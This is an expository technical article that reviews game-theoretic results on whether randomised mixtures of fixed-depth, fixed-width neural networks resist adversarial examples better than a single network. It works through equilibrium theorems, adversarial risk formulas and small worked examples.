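# Do randomised mixtures of neural networks resist adversarial examples better than a single network of the same depth and width?

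## Adversarial examples, pure and mixed strategies, and the meaning of fixed size

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a label such as "panda" or "car" to a picture. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. Since 2013 researchers have tried to build classifiers that resist such changes. One proposal, from game theory, is to keep several networks of the same size and draw one at random for each picture. An attacker who cannot predict the draw needs a change that works against many of the networks at once.

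### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took pictures that a network labelled correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a different label. The search succeeded for every network and sample they tried. AlexNet, then a leading image-recognition network, labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich", though the average distortion was only about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise does much less damage. A network still correctly labelled about half of the handwritten digits under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them.

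Some of these changes also fool networks other than the one the attacker worked on. In the digit experiments, changes made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on 20.3% of the images, while changes made for the smaller network fooled the larger one on 6.6%. Choosing at random among several networks does not help against a change that fools them all.

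Networks with random weights can also be vulnerable to adversarial examples, so the weakness does not come from training alone. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves this for convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. When their weights are random, a single step along the gradient flips the label with probability at least 0.95. For typical inputs, the length of that step is of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector and d is the number of values in it, so the relative change shrinks as images get larger. The proof assumes a constant number of layers, smooth activation functions and layers that do not widen much from one to the next.

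### Budget, adversarial training and adversarial risk

The budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value; the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. A standard ℓ∞ budget for small colour photographs is 8/255, which lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 steps on its 0-to-255 scale.

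Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's task as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, D for the distribution of pictures x with their labels y, and δ for the attacker's change. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the right label. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the allowed change that raises the loss most for a given network. The defender then chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss as low as possible, which is the outer minimum.

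The inner problem is hard to solve exactly. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which usually starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Each step moves the input a short distance α in a direction that raises the loss. If this takes the input outside the budget, the projection Π brings it back within it. Adversarial training runs such an attack on each batch of training pictures and updates the weights using the perturbed pictures instead of the originals.

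Adversarial training had a large but uneven effect in 2017. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an ordinarily trained network had 99.2% accuracy on clean images and 6.4% under a one-step attack. With adversarial training, the same design had 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack Mądry and colleagues ran. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, their best network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under attack.

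Training needs a loss with useful gradients, but an operator cares about wrong labels. Adversarial risk therefore replaces the loss L with 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and takes the expected value when each input is replaced by the worst one within the budget. Robust accuracy is one minus this risk. Experimenters can only estimate robust accuracy by running a particular attack, and a weak attack makes the estimate too high. For example, the CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1% accuracy under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

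### Matching pennies with two networks

In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal them together. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss.

A pure strategy is a fixed choice, such as always showing heads. It loses every round to an opponent who knows it. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the choices. A player who shows heads and tails with probability 1/2 each wins half the rounds on average, even if the opponent knows those odds. Any other odds do worse against such an opponent. If the player shows heads 60% of the time, the opponent bets on heads and wins 60% of the rounds.

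Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) apply the game to classifiers in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*. Take one picture and two networks that both label it correctly. Suppose each network can be fooled by some allowed change to the picture, but no single allowed change fools both. If the defender always uses the same network, the attacker can choose the change that fools it and succeed every time. If the defender instead picks one of the two at random with equal odds, the attacker succeeds half the time. With M such networks, no two of which are fooled by the same change, and equal odds of picking each, the attacker succeeds once in M queries on average.

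For classifiers, a pure strategy is one fixed, deterministic network. A mixture is a probability distribution over networks, called its members, from which the defender draws one for each query. A mixture with finitely many members is a randomised ensemble. It returns the output of the drawn member, without taking a vote among the members.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The inputs are points on a line. Half of the data has the label −1 and lies at 0. The other half has the label +1 and is split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker may move any point by at most 1. The classifier f₁ outputs +1 to the left of −1/2 and −1 to the right of it. Its mirror image, f₂, outputs +1 to the right of 1/2 and −1 to the left of it.

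Each classifier mislabels a quarter of the data without an attacker and all of it with one. For instance, f₁ already mislabels the points at 1, and the attacker makes it mislabel the rest by moving the points at 0 to −1 and the points at −1 to 0.

If the defender instead draws f₁ or f₂ with probability 1/2 each, the attacker can still fool both on the +1 points by moving them to 0, which adds 1/2 to the risk. For the points at 0, the attacker faces a game of matching pennies, because moving them to −1 fools only f₁ and moving them to 1 fools only f₂. Either move works half the time and adds 1/4. The adversarial risk therefore falls from 1 to 3/4.

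That gain is relative to f₁ and f₂. A classifier that labels every point +1 has an adversarial risk of 1/2 on the same data, which is lower than the mixture's. Whether mixing helps therefore depends on which single classifiers the defender could have used instead.

### Order of play

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. If the attacker in the example always moved the points at 0 to 1, a defender who knew this would switch to f₁ and cut the risk to 1/2. If the attacker flips a coin between −1 and 1, neither f₁ nor f₂ brings the risk below 3/4. If the defender can use only these two classifiers, both players mixing half and half is a Nash equilibrium.

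Real attackers can usually study the deployed classifier before designing their changes. Game theorists model this order of play with the Stackelberg equilibrium, which *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria of Large General-Sum Games* (2019) defines compactly. A leader commits to a strategy, possibly a mixed one, and a follower sees the commitment and plays the best response to it. The leader chooses the commitment that gives it the best outcome once the follower has responded. The follower gains nothing by randomising. Meunier and colleagues show that an attacker does not either, because against any given mixture there is a best attack that sends each input to one fixed point.

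*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) distinguishes committing to a mixed strategy from drawing a pure strategy and then committing to that. In the second case, the follower sees the result of the draw before acting, so the leader might as well have picked the best pure strategy. An operator who drew one network at random and ran it for a year would be in this position once the attacker worked out which network it was. The defence therefore needs a new draw for each query.

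### The default threat model

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues set out the usual assumptions about the attacker. The attacker has complete access to the classifier, including its architecture, gradients and any preprocessing, and can query it without limit. For a mixture, this means the attacker knows every member and its probability. The attacker also moves after the defender. The only hidden information is which member will be drawn to answer, and the attacker can't influence that draw.

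Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, write the adversarial risk of a mixture under these assumptions, for members f₁ to f_M with probabilities p₁ to p_M, in this form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\,\mathbf{1}\{f_i(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big]$$

The term after p_i is 1 if member i gives the wrong label and 0 otherwise. Because the sum over members is inside the maximum, the attacker must choose one change to use against all of them.

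If the attacker saw the draw, the maximum would move inside the sum. The attacker would choose the worst change for each member, and the mixture's risk would be the average of its members' risks. An average cannot be lower than its smallest term, so no mixture could have a lower risk than its best member. In the example on the line, that average is 1, so the drop to 3/4 comes entirely from hiding the draw.

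The formula measures expected error per query, not the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. That chance is higher whenever the attack works on some random draws but not all.

### What fixed depth and width restrict

A network's depth is its number of layers, and its width is the number of units in a layer. A fixed-size class contains all networks with a given depth, width and layer structure, so its members differ only in their weights. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (Gao, Liu and Yu, 2022) treats choosing a network from such a class as choosing K real numbers, where K is the number of weights. Training can give these numbers any values but cannot add layers or units.

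The restriction matters because size itself improves robustness. Gao and colleagues note that the lowest achievable adversarial loss cannot rise when depth and width grow. Mądry and colleagues started with a very small MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and found that the loss under attack fell as they repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks trained against PGD ended up giving every picture the same label, although the same networks could learn the task well from clean pictures. Their explanation is that the boundary between classes has to avoid a whole region around each training picture, which takes a more complicated curve than separating single points.

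Comparing a mixture of small networks with one large network would therefore confuse the effect of randomness with the effect of size. It would also be a mistake to place no limit on the single classifier. Several theorems about optimal deterministic classifiers allow any measurable function, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues warn that such results do not directly apply to networks with a set number of layers.

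Within a fixed-size class, the best mixture is never worse than the best single network, because a mixture may put all its probability on one network. Showing that a mixture can be strictly better requires a proof, and obtaining that advantage in practice requires engineering. In a July 2022 paper, Gao and colleagues gave a theorem that compares pure and mixed play on a finite data set, and closed with the remark that mixed strategies provably have "more power than pure strategy" when depth and width are fixed. They listed practical methods for using mixed strategies in deep learning as future work.

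### Three budgets

Fixing depth and width limits the size of the network that answers a query, but not the number of such networks the operator keeps. The operator has at least three quantities to watch, and how an ensemble changes them depends on how it uses its members. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value for a single network.

| Classifier | Size of the network that answers | Computation per query | Parameters stored |
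|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Randomised ensemble of M members | 1 | 1 | M |
| Deterministic ensemble that runs all M members | M | M | M |

Dbouk and Shanbhag report that one pass through ResNet-20, a small image network, takes 81 million arithmetic operations. A deterministic ensemble of four such networks takes 324 million per query because every member has to run, while a randomised ensemble of four still takes 81 million. With the larger ResNet-18, the deterministic ensemble takes 4.4 billion and the randomised one 1.1 billion. Both kinds of ensemble need the same memory, apart from the few numbers that record the probabilities.

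A randomised ensemble thus suits an operator who has ample storage but little time or power for each query. An operator with the opposite constraint might do better to use the same M-fold storage for one larger network, but the fixed-size comparison excludes larger networks by definition.

A mixture can have infinitely many members and take up little more memory than one network if the defender keeps one set of weights and adds fresh random noise to it at each query. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues count this as a mixture too, because every noisy copy has the same depth and width. However, all its members are variations on the same weights.

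## Equilibrium arguments for randomising, with no limit on the classifier

The game-theoretic argument for randomising treats attacker and defender as players in a zero-sum game. If that game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, the attacker can exploit whichever single network the defender picks, so the defender should randomise. Between 2019 and 2022 several groups tried to turn this reasoning into theorems about classifiers with no limit on depth or width. Some of the theorems favour mixtures, while others show that a single classifier does just as well.

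### Spam, fraud and intrusion games

Game theorists also recommend randomised classifiers for catching spam, fraud and intrusions. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021), the defender may use any rule that sorts messages into legitimate and malicious ones, an idea from an earlier model by Dritsoula and colleagues. The attacker gains from each attack that gets through and may lose when the defender catches one. False alarms reduce the defender's payoff.

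This game has equilibria only in mixed strategies. If the filter were fixed, attackers would all send the most profitable message that it lets through. Suppose one kind of fraud earns 100 when it goes undetected, another earns 50, and a detected fraud earns nothing. If the defender blocks 60% of the first kind and 20% of the second, the attacker earns an average of 40 from either and gains nothing by switching. For each message, the defender draws a random number between 0 and 1 and blocks the message if its assigned detection probability is at least that number.

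The result does not carry over directly to adversarial examples. A spammer can write any message, while an attacker who alters pictures starts from a given picture and can change it only within the budget. Also, a spam filter is needed only because spammers exist, while a picture classifier would be needed even without an attacker.

### No pure equilibrium against a penalised attacker

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, study the adversarial example game with two labels, +1 and −1. Earlier zero-sum treatments often gave each player finitely many strategies. Here the defender can choose any classifier that outputs the sign of a continuous function, and the attacker chooses a rule, which can depend on the label, for moving each input by at most ε. Either label can occur at any point in the input space, so even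 the best classifier makes some mistakes.

The attacker also pays a penalty for moving inputs, so the game becomes

$$\inf_{h}\;\sup_{\phi}\;\big[\,R(h,\phi)-\lambda\,\Omega(\phi)\,\big]$$

where R(h, φ) is the error rate of classifier h under attack φ, Ω is the penalty and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Pinot and colleagues consider two penalties. The mass penalty is the share of inputs that the attacker moves, which stands for a limit on the number of attempts. The norm penalty is the average distance moved. The budget ε stays in force under both.

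Because of the penalty, the best attack moves only correctly classified inputs that lie within ε of the boundary. Moving any other input would incur the penalty without causing a new error. Under the mass penalty, the attack can move these inputs anywhere on the wrong side of the boundary, but under the norm penalty it moves them only as far as the boundary, where every answer counts as an error.

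The defender's best response to a known attack is to give each region the label that is more common there after the attack. The inputs that h labels +1 and that lie within ε of the boundary form a strip. The attacker moves every +1 input out of this strip and leaves the −1 inputs there, because h already mislabels them. The strip then contains only −1 inputs, so the defender should relabel it −1. This moves the boundary, so the original attack is no longer the best response. Pinot and colleagues conclude that no pure Nash equilibrium exists under either penalty.

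The proof needs a boundary that the attacker can exploit. If 90% of the inputs at every location have the label −1, no attack can change the answer of a classifier that always answers −1. This classifier and an attacker that does nothing are then in equilibrium, so the theorem needs an exception for such cases.

Its dependence on the penalty matters more. Without a penalty, the attacker loses nothing by making useless moves, and Pinot and colleagues give an example that has a pure equilibrium. It has two bell curves on a line, one for each label, with the boundary halfway between them. The attacker pushes every input towards the other label's side by the full budget, including inputs that cannot cross the boundary and those already on the wrong side. Both curves shift inwards by the same amount, so the best boundary stays where it was and neither player can improve. They call this equilibrium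 pathological because no real attacker would alter every image a car's camera might receive, but the usual definition of adversarial risk has no penalty.

### A mixture that beats a given classifier

The second theorem of Pinot and colleagues shows how to improve on a classifier h₁ by mixing. Let φ be the best attack on h₁ and h₂ the defender's best response to φ. The mixture uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ with probability 1 − α. Under the mass penalty, its worst-case score is strictly lower than that of h₁ whenever

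$$\max(\lambda,\,1-\lambda)<\alpha<1.$$

A similar result with a different range for α holds under the norm penalty.

In the proof, h₂ is a copy of h₁ with the labels in the strip switched from +1 to −1. Only four groups of inputs can then change their contribution to the score. The table gives the attacker's best result on each group, measured as the probability of an error minus any penalty.

| Inputs | Against h₁ alone | Against the mixture |
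|---|---|---|
| Label +1, inside the strip | 1 − λ | 1 − λ |
| Label −1, inside the strip | 1 | α |
| Label +1, beyond the strip but within reach of it | 0 | 0 |
| Label −1, across the boundary and within reach of the strip | 1 − λ | α − λ |

The defender gains 1 − α on each −1 input in the second and fourth rows. The condition on α keeps the other two rows unchanged. In the third row, for example, the attacker could now push a +1 input into the strip and fool h₂. This works with probability 1 − α and incurs a penalty of λ, so the attacker has no reason to do it when α is above 1 − λ.

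The table also shows that the guaranteed gain can be small. Since α must exceed 1 − λ, the gain per affected input is less than λ, so it shrinks to zero as the penalty λ does. With λ = 0.1, h₁ must keep more than 90% of the weight, and the overall gain is less than a tenth of the share of inputs in those two rows.

Pinot and colleagues illustrate the idea with a drawing of two sets of points on either side of a straight boundary:

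- The attacker can fool the original classifier on 8 points.
- Adversarial training bends the boundary, which prevents 5 of these attacks and makes 4 new ones possible. The count falls to 8 − 5 + 4 = 7.
- A mixture with equal weights makes 6 of the old attacks work only half the time and adds 3 new ones that also work half the time. The expected count is 2 + 6 × ½ + 3 × ½ = 6.5.

The drawing shows why uncertainty can help, but it is not a case of the theorem, which requires α to be above 1/2. It also does not show that mixing is the best choice, because the mixture does better than the boundary that adversarial training produced in the drawing but worse than its own second classifier. That classifier differs from the first only in one strip beside the boundary. On its own, it would avoid the 6 old attacks and suffer the 3 new ones in full, for a count of 2 + 3 = 5.

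### From "each one loses" to "the best one loses"

Even if for each single classifier some mixture has a lower risk, the best mixtures may not have a lower risk than the best single classifiers. Suppose the single classifiers have risks of 0.6, 0.51, 0.501 and so on, and for each there is a mixture whose risk is halfway between that number and 0.5. Each single classifier does worse than its mixture, but the risks of both kinds approach 0.5 and never go below it. A strict advantage for mixtures follows only if a best single classifier exists, because a mixture that beats that one beats all the others too. Pinot and colleagues do not prove that one exists in their game.

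The same gap affects their conclusion about transferable attacks, which are designed to work against many classifiers. They argue that an attack chosen before seeing the classifier always does strictly worse than one tailored to it. The absence of an equilibrium implies this only if each player has a strategy that achieves its best guaranteed result. Otherwise these two results can be equal as limits that neither player attains.

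We can also infer little about how good a single classifier is from the absence of an equilibrium. Pinot and colleagues infer that adversarial training "will never achieve a perfect defense", because a new attack becomes the best one each time the classifier changes. But a defender who commits first cares about the error rate under the worst attack, and a classifier can have the lowest such rate of any without being part of an equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, heads and tails are equally good pure strategies against an opponent who sees the choice, although the game has no pure equilibrium.

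### When the attacker randomises too

Pinot and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists once both players can mix. Meunier and colleagues answered this in 2021 for the standard attacker, who has a budget and no penalty. Their result covers any number of labels and any set of classifiers that a list of parameters can describe, including a set of neural networks.

An attacker who has to commit first may need to randomise. In the earlier example with points at −1, 0 and 1, a fixed attack guarantees a risk of only 1/2 against a defender who then picks f₁ or f₂. Choosing the attack by a coin flip guarantees 3/4, which equals the adversarial risk of the half-and-half mixture.

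When the two players' guarantees are equal in this way, the game has a zero duality gap, which means that neither player loses anything by moving first. Three quantities help to state the general result. Let V_attack be the highest risk that an attacker can guarantee by committing first, V_mix the lowest adversarial risk that mixtures can approach, and V_single the lowest that single classifiers can approach. They always satisfy

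$$V_{\text{attack}}\;\le\;V_{\text{mix}}\;\le\;V_{\text{single}}.$$

Meunier and colleagues prove that the first two are equal. They treat an attack as a change to the whole distribution of inputs, in which the attacker may spread the probability at one point over any points within the budget. The set of distributions the attacker can produce is convex, because a blend of two attacks is another attack. The set is also compact, and the expected error is linear in each player's choice, so the equality follows from Fan's minimax theorem. If the attacker had to use fixed moves, the set would not be convex, since a blend of "always left" and "always right" is a random move rather than a fixed one.

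The theorem requires a bounded loss that is upper semicontinuous in the input, meaning that it may jump up at a point but not down. The count of wrong labels qualifies for networks with continuous activation functions if an input exactly on the boundary counts as an error. Approximate equilibria then exist to any desired accuracy. An exact equilibrium exists when the defender chooses among finitely many classifiers. For infinite sets, Meunier and colleagues prove that one exists under extra conditions. One of these conditions rules out upward jumps in the loss as the weights change, and the count of wrong labels generally violates it.

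A defender who moves second gains nothing by mixing. Against a fixed distribution of altered inputs, a mixture's error is the average of its members' errors, and at least one member does no worse than that average. V_attack is therefore the same whether or not the defender may mix. Since a zero duality gap means that V_mix equals V_attack, the benefit of mixing, V_single − V_mix, equals what a defender restricted to single classifiers loses by having to move first. That loss may be zero, so the theorem does not show that mixing helps.

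With only f₁ and f₂ available, that loss is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. This loss disappears when the defender may use any classifier, because always answering +1 has a risk of 1/2 and no mixture can do better. The attacker can move the points at −1 and 1 to 0. Half the data there then has each label, so every classifier, random or not, is wrong half the time. This attack and the constant classifier form a pure equilibrium.

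### Single classifiers that reach the optimum

For two labels, the constant classifier's success in that example reflects a general result. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, showed that a matching problem between the two classes determines the lowest possible adversarial risk. When both labels are equally common, the formula is

$$R^{*}=\tfrac12\,\big[\,1-D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)\,\big].$$

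Here p₀ and p₁ are the distributions of inputs with each label. D_ε is the smallest possible share of pairs more than 2ε apart when each input of one class is paired with an input of the other.

If two inputs with opposite labels are at most 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to their midpoint, where any label is wrong for one of them. Randomising the answer does not help. If the classifier outputs +1 with probability q, it misclassifies one input with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q, so it makes one error per pair on average, whatever q is. The bound therefore holds for mixtures too.

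For example, suppose every input with label −1 is at 0, those with label +1 are split equally between 1 and 5, and the budget is 1. Half the pairs can be within a distance of 2, so D_ε = 1/2 and the lowest possible risk is 1/4. A single threshold at 3 achieves this risk, because it mislabels the +1 inputs at 1, which make up a quarter of the data, and the attacker cannot push any other input across it.

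If all inputs of one class are more than 2ε from all inputs of the other, D_ε is 1 and the lowest risk is 0. As Meunier and colleagues note, a simple deterministic rule achieves this by giving each input the label of the nearer class, so randomising cannot lower the risk any further.

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) extends the formula to unequal classes. It also proves that the game between attacker and defender has a pure Nash equilibrium when inputs are lists of real numbers, such as pixel values. In some more general spaces, it guarantees only pure strategies that come as close to the optimum as desired. The defender may label any measurable region +1, which covers practically any region one could describe.

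Their proof for real-valued inputs uses an inequality about sets. Let v(A) be the probability that an input starts within ε of region A, so that the attacker can push it in. Then for any two regions A and B,

$$v(A\cup B)+v(A\cap B)\;\le\;v(A)+v(B).$$

If one classifier labels the region A as +1 and another labels the region B as +1, the inequality, applied to these regions and to their complements, implies that the classifiers for the union and the intersection have a total adversarial risk no higher than that of the original two. At least one of the new classifiers therefore has an adversarial risk no higher than the average of the original two. A defender who can use any region can always use the union and the intersection.

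*On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) studies the defender's best classifier. Without an attacker, the best classifier picks the more likely label at each point. With an attacker, the loss at one point depends on the labels throughout the surrounding ball of radius ε, so the defender cannot choose the best label one point at a time. It is not obvious that a best classifier exists, because for every classifier there might be a better one.

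Awasthi and colleagues prove that an optimal classifier exists for two labels, whichever norm is used to measure the attacker's budget. They also show that, for at least one optimal classifier, every point lies in some ball of radius ε in which all points have the same label. Switching the label of a region too thin to hold such a ball never raises the risk, because the attacker could already move any input in that region to a point with the other label. The extended version of their paper corrects two errors in the theorem statements of the original conference paper.

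Knowing that an optimal classifier exists does not provide a way to find it. Training usually minimises a smoother loss instead of the number of errors. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that, for two labels and under an assumption about the data, minimising a convex loss reliably leads to the lowest adversarial risk if and only if the optimal classifier is essentially unique. A defender could therefore fail to reach the optimum in training even with no limit on the classifier's form.

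### Why the theorems are compatible

The results differ in the attacker they assume and in the classifiers they allow.

| Result | Attacker | Classifiers allowed | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues | Budget and penalty, fixed moves | Signs of continuous functions, two labels | No pure equilibrium; mixing improves any classifier with an attackable boundary |
| Meunier and colleagues | Budget only, may randomise | Any set described by parameters, any number of labels | Zero duality gap when the defender mixes |
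| Pydi and Jog (2022) | Budget only, may randomise | All measurable regions, two labels | A pure equilibrium exists for real-valued inputs |
| Awasthi and colleagues | Budget only | All measurable regions, two labels | A best single classifier exists |

Pydi and Jog attribute their disagreement with Pinot and colleagues to the penalty, which they describe as a replacement for the budget, although Pinot and colleagues keep both. But the mass penalty is never more than λ, so it lowers the worst-case score of any classifier or mixture by at most λ. When every measurable two-label classifier is available, the best mixture and the best single classifier have equal risk without a penalty, so adding the mass penalty can make their risks differ by at most λ.

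The theorem of Meunier and colleagues is also consistent with a pure equilibrium, since a pure strategy is a mixture that puts all its probability on one classifier. Where a pure equilibrium exists, V_attack, V_mix and V_single are equal. This equality is a result for two labels. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point to a counterexample with more than two labels, in which the best mixture strictly beats every single classifier even though all classifiers are available.

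For two labels and an unpenalised attacker, any advantage from mixing must therefore come from limits on the single classifiers. A network of fixed depth and width has such limits, because the union or intersection of two regions that it can represent may need a larger network. Meunier and colleagues' theorem still applies to these networks, but it does not show whether V_mix is lower than V_single or equal to it.

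## What is proved for networks of fixed depth and width

Gao, Liu and Yu (2022) prove that, for networks of fixed depth and width, the best mixture has a worst-case loss no higher than that of the best single network. They do not prove that its loss is lower for any particular depth and width.

### Networks, attacks and loss

Gao, Liu and Yu study the class of ReLU networks with a fixed depth D and width W. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a bias to each result and replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer keeps negative numbers and outputs one score per label, and the network's prediction is the label with the highest score. Fixing D and W also fixes the number K of weights and biases. Each weight and bias lies between −E and E for some bound E, so every network in the class is a point Θ in a K-dimensional box.

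The bound makes little difference in practice, because computers store numbers of limited size anyway, but the theory depends on it. If a network labels every training picture correctly under attack, scaling up its last layer lowers the cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Without a bound, the scaling could continue forever, so no best network would exist.

The comparison of pure and mixed play uses a finite data set of N labelled pictures. An attack A is a list of N altered pictures x′₁, …, x′_N, each within the budget of its original. The defender wants a low average loss and the attacker a high one:

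$$\varphi(\Theta,A)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(C_\Theta(x'_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here C_Θ(x′ᵢ) are the network's scores. The existence results rely on two properties of this game. First, the average loss is continuous, so a small change in the weights or the altered pictures changes it only a little. Second, the set of networks and the set of attacks are both compact, which for lists of numbers means closed and bounded.

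### Three games on the same data

Gao, Liu and Yu compare three versions of the game.

| Game | What the players do | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Defender first | The defender commits to one network; the attacker sees it and responds | V_single |
| Attacker first | The attacker commits to one fixed attack; the defender sees it and picks a network | V_fixed |
| Simultaneous | Both choose at once and may use mixed strategies | V_mix |

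V_single and V_mix have the same roles as before, but here they measure average loss on the data set instead of adversarial risk.

When the defender moves first, the game is adversarial training, which chooses weights to minimise the loss under the worst attack. Because the loss is continuous and the sets of weights and attacks are compact, some network attains that minimum. A mixture that beats this network therefore beats every network in the class. Pinot and colleagues had no guarantee that a minimum was attained in their game.

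When the attacker moves first, it looks for the altered data set that maximises the lowest loss any network can achieve. Gao, Liu and Yu connect this game to attackers who have no access to the network they want to fool. V_fixed is not the same quantity as V_attack in the previous section, because the attacker could randomise there but cannot here.

### Glicksberg's theorem

The simultaneous game may have no equilibrium in pure strategies. For mixed strategies, Gao, Liu and Yu rely on Irving Glicksberg's 1952 theorem that a Nash equilibrium exists if every player has a compact set of pure strategies and the payoffs are continuous.

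For a zero-sum game, a grid shows why these conditions are enough:

1. Choose finitely many networks and finitely many attacks, spaced so closely that replacing any strategy with a nearby one from the grid changes the loss by at most η. Compactness and continuity make this possible.
2. The game restricted to the grid is finite, and every finite zero-sum game has a mixed equilibrium.
3. In the full game, neither player can gain more than η by leaving that equilibrium, because every other strategy has a near-equivalent on the grid.
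4. Let η shrink to zero. Compactness ensures that some sequence of these approximate equilibria converges, and continuity ensures that the limit is an exact one.

The exact equilibrium may spread its probability over infinitely many networks, but by step 3 a finite mixture can come as close to V_mix as desired. The theorem gives no useful limit on how many networks this requires, and no training method.

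With a finite data set, the attacker's set of choices is compact, because an attack consists of N points in N closed balls. With a general distribution of pictures, an attack is a function on infinitely many inputs. Gao, Liu and Yu remark that their equilibrium result extends to this case if every network in the class has exactly one best attack. Taken literally, this assumption never holds for their class, because the box of weights includes the network with all weights zero, and every attack on that network is equally good. Meunier and colleagues had avoided this problem a year earlier by letting the attacker choose a distribution of altered inputs. Their theorem gives an exact mixed equilibrium for any data distribution when the loss is continuous and the weights are bounded.

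### The order of the three values

Proposition 6.2 of Gao, Liu and Yu states that

$$V_{\text{single}}\;\ge\;V_{\text{mix}}\;\ge\;V_{\text{fixed}}.$$

Let Θ\* be the best single network, A\* the best fixed attack, and (μ, ν) a mixed equilibrium, where μ is a distribution over networks and ν a distribution over attacks. Write φ(μ, ν) for the expected loss when both players draw at random. Then

$$V_{\text{single}}=\max_A\varphi(\Theta^*,A)\;\ge\;\varphi(\Theta^*,\nu)\;\ge\;\varphi(\mu,\nu)=V_{\text{mix}}.$$

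The first inequality holds because the worst attack on Θ\* does at least as much damage as an average over attacks. The second holds because, at equilibrium, the defender cannot lower the loss against ν by switching from μ to Θ\*.

The lower half of the ordering uses the same reasoning from the attacker's side:

$$V_{\text{fixed}}=\min_\Theta\varphi(\Theta,A^*)\;\le\;\varphi(\mu,A^*)\;\le\;\varphi(\mu,\nu)=V_{\text{mix}}.$$

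The network that performs best against A\* does at least as well against it as an average over networks does. If A\* did more damage to μ than ν does, the attacker would switch to A\*.

### Announcing the mixture and hiding the draw

A real attacker does not choose at the same moment as the defender. Gao, Liu and Yu consider mixed strategies unrealistic for this application and prefer games in which one player moves first. However, V_mix is also the lowest loss a defender can guarantee when moving first, by publishing a mixture and keeping secret only which network is drawn.

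Suppose the defender publishes μ. In equilibrium ν is a best response to μ, so no attack can push the loss above V_mix. No other mixture guarantees less. An attacker could answer any mixture with ν, and against ν every network has an expected loss of at least V_mix, so every mixture does too. Therefore

$$V_{\text{mix}}=\min_{\mu}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{\Theta\sim\mu}\,L\big(C_\Theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

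The maximum is inside the sum because the attacker can choose the change to each picture separately. This is the adversarial risk of a mixture under the default threat model, except that it uses a loss instead of an error count.

### The two-by-two matrix

Gao, Liu and Yu show with a small game that both inequalities can be strict. The defender picks a row and wants a low number, the attacker picks a column and wants a high one, and a lies between 0 and 1. With the rows read as networks and the columns as attacks, the game is:

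| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0 | −a |
| Network 2 | −1 | 0 |

When a = 1/2, if the defender commits to one network, the attacker picks the column with the 0, so V_single = 0 whichever network it is. If the attacker commits to attack 1, the defender chooses network 2 and gets −1. If the attacker commits to attack 2, the defender can do no better than −1/2, so V_fixed = −1/2.

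If the defender draws network 1 with probability p, attack 1 yields −(1 − p) on average and attack 2 yields −p/2. Both yield −1/3 at p = 2/3. At any other p, one of the attacks yields more, so V_mix = −1/3. In equilibrium, the attacker uses attack 1 a third of the time, which gives both networks an expected loss of −1/3. For general a, the defender uses network 1 with probability 1/(1 + a), and the value is −a/(1 + a).

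Adding 1 to every entry turns the numbers into possible error rates without changing anyone's best strategy. The best single network then has a worst-case error rate of 1, the mixture has 2/3, and the attacker can guarantee 1/2 with a fixed attack.

### At least as good or strictly better

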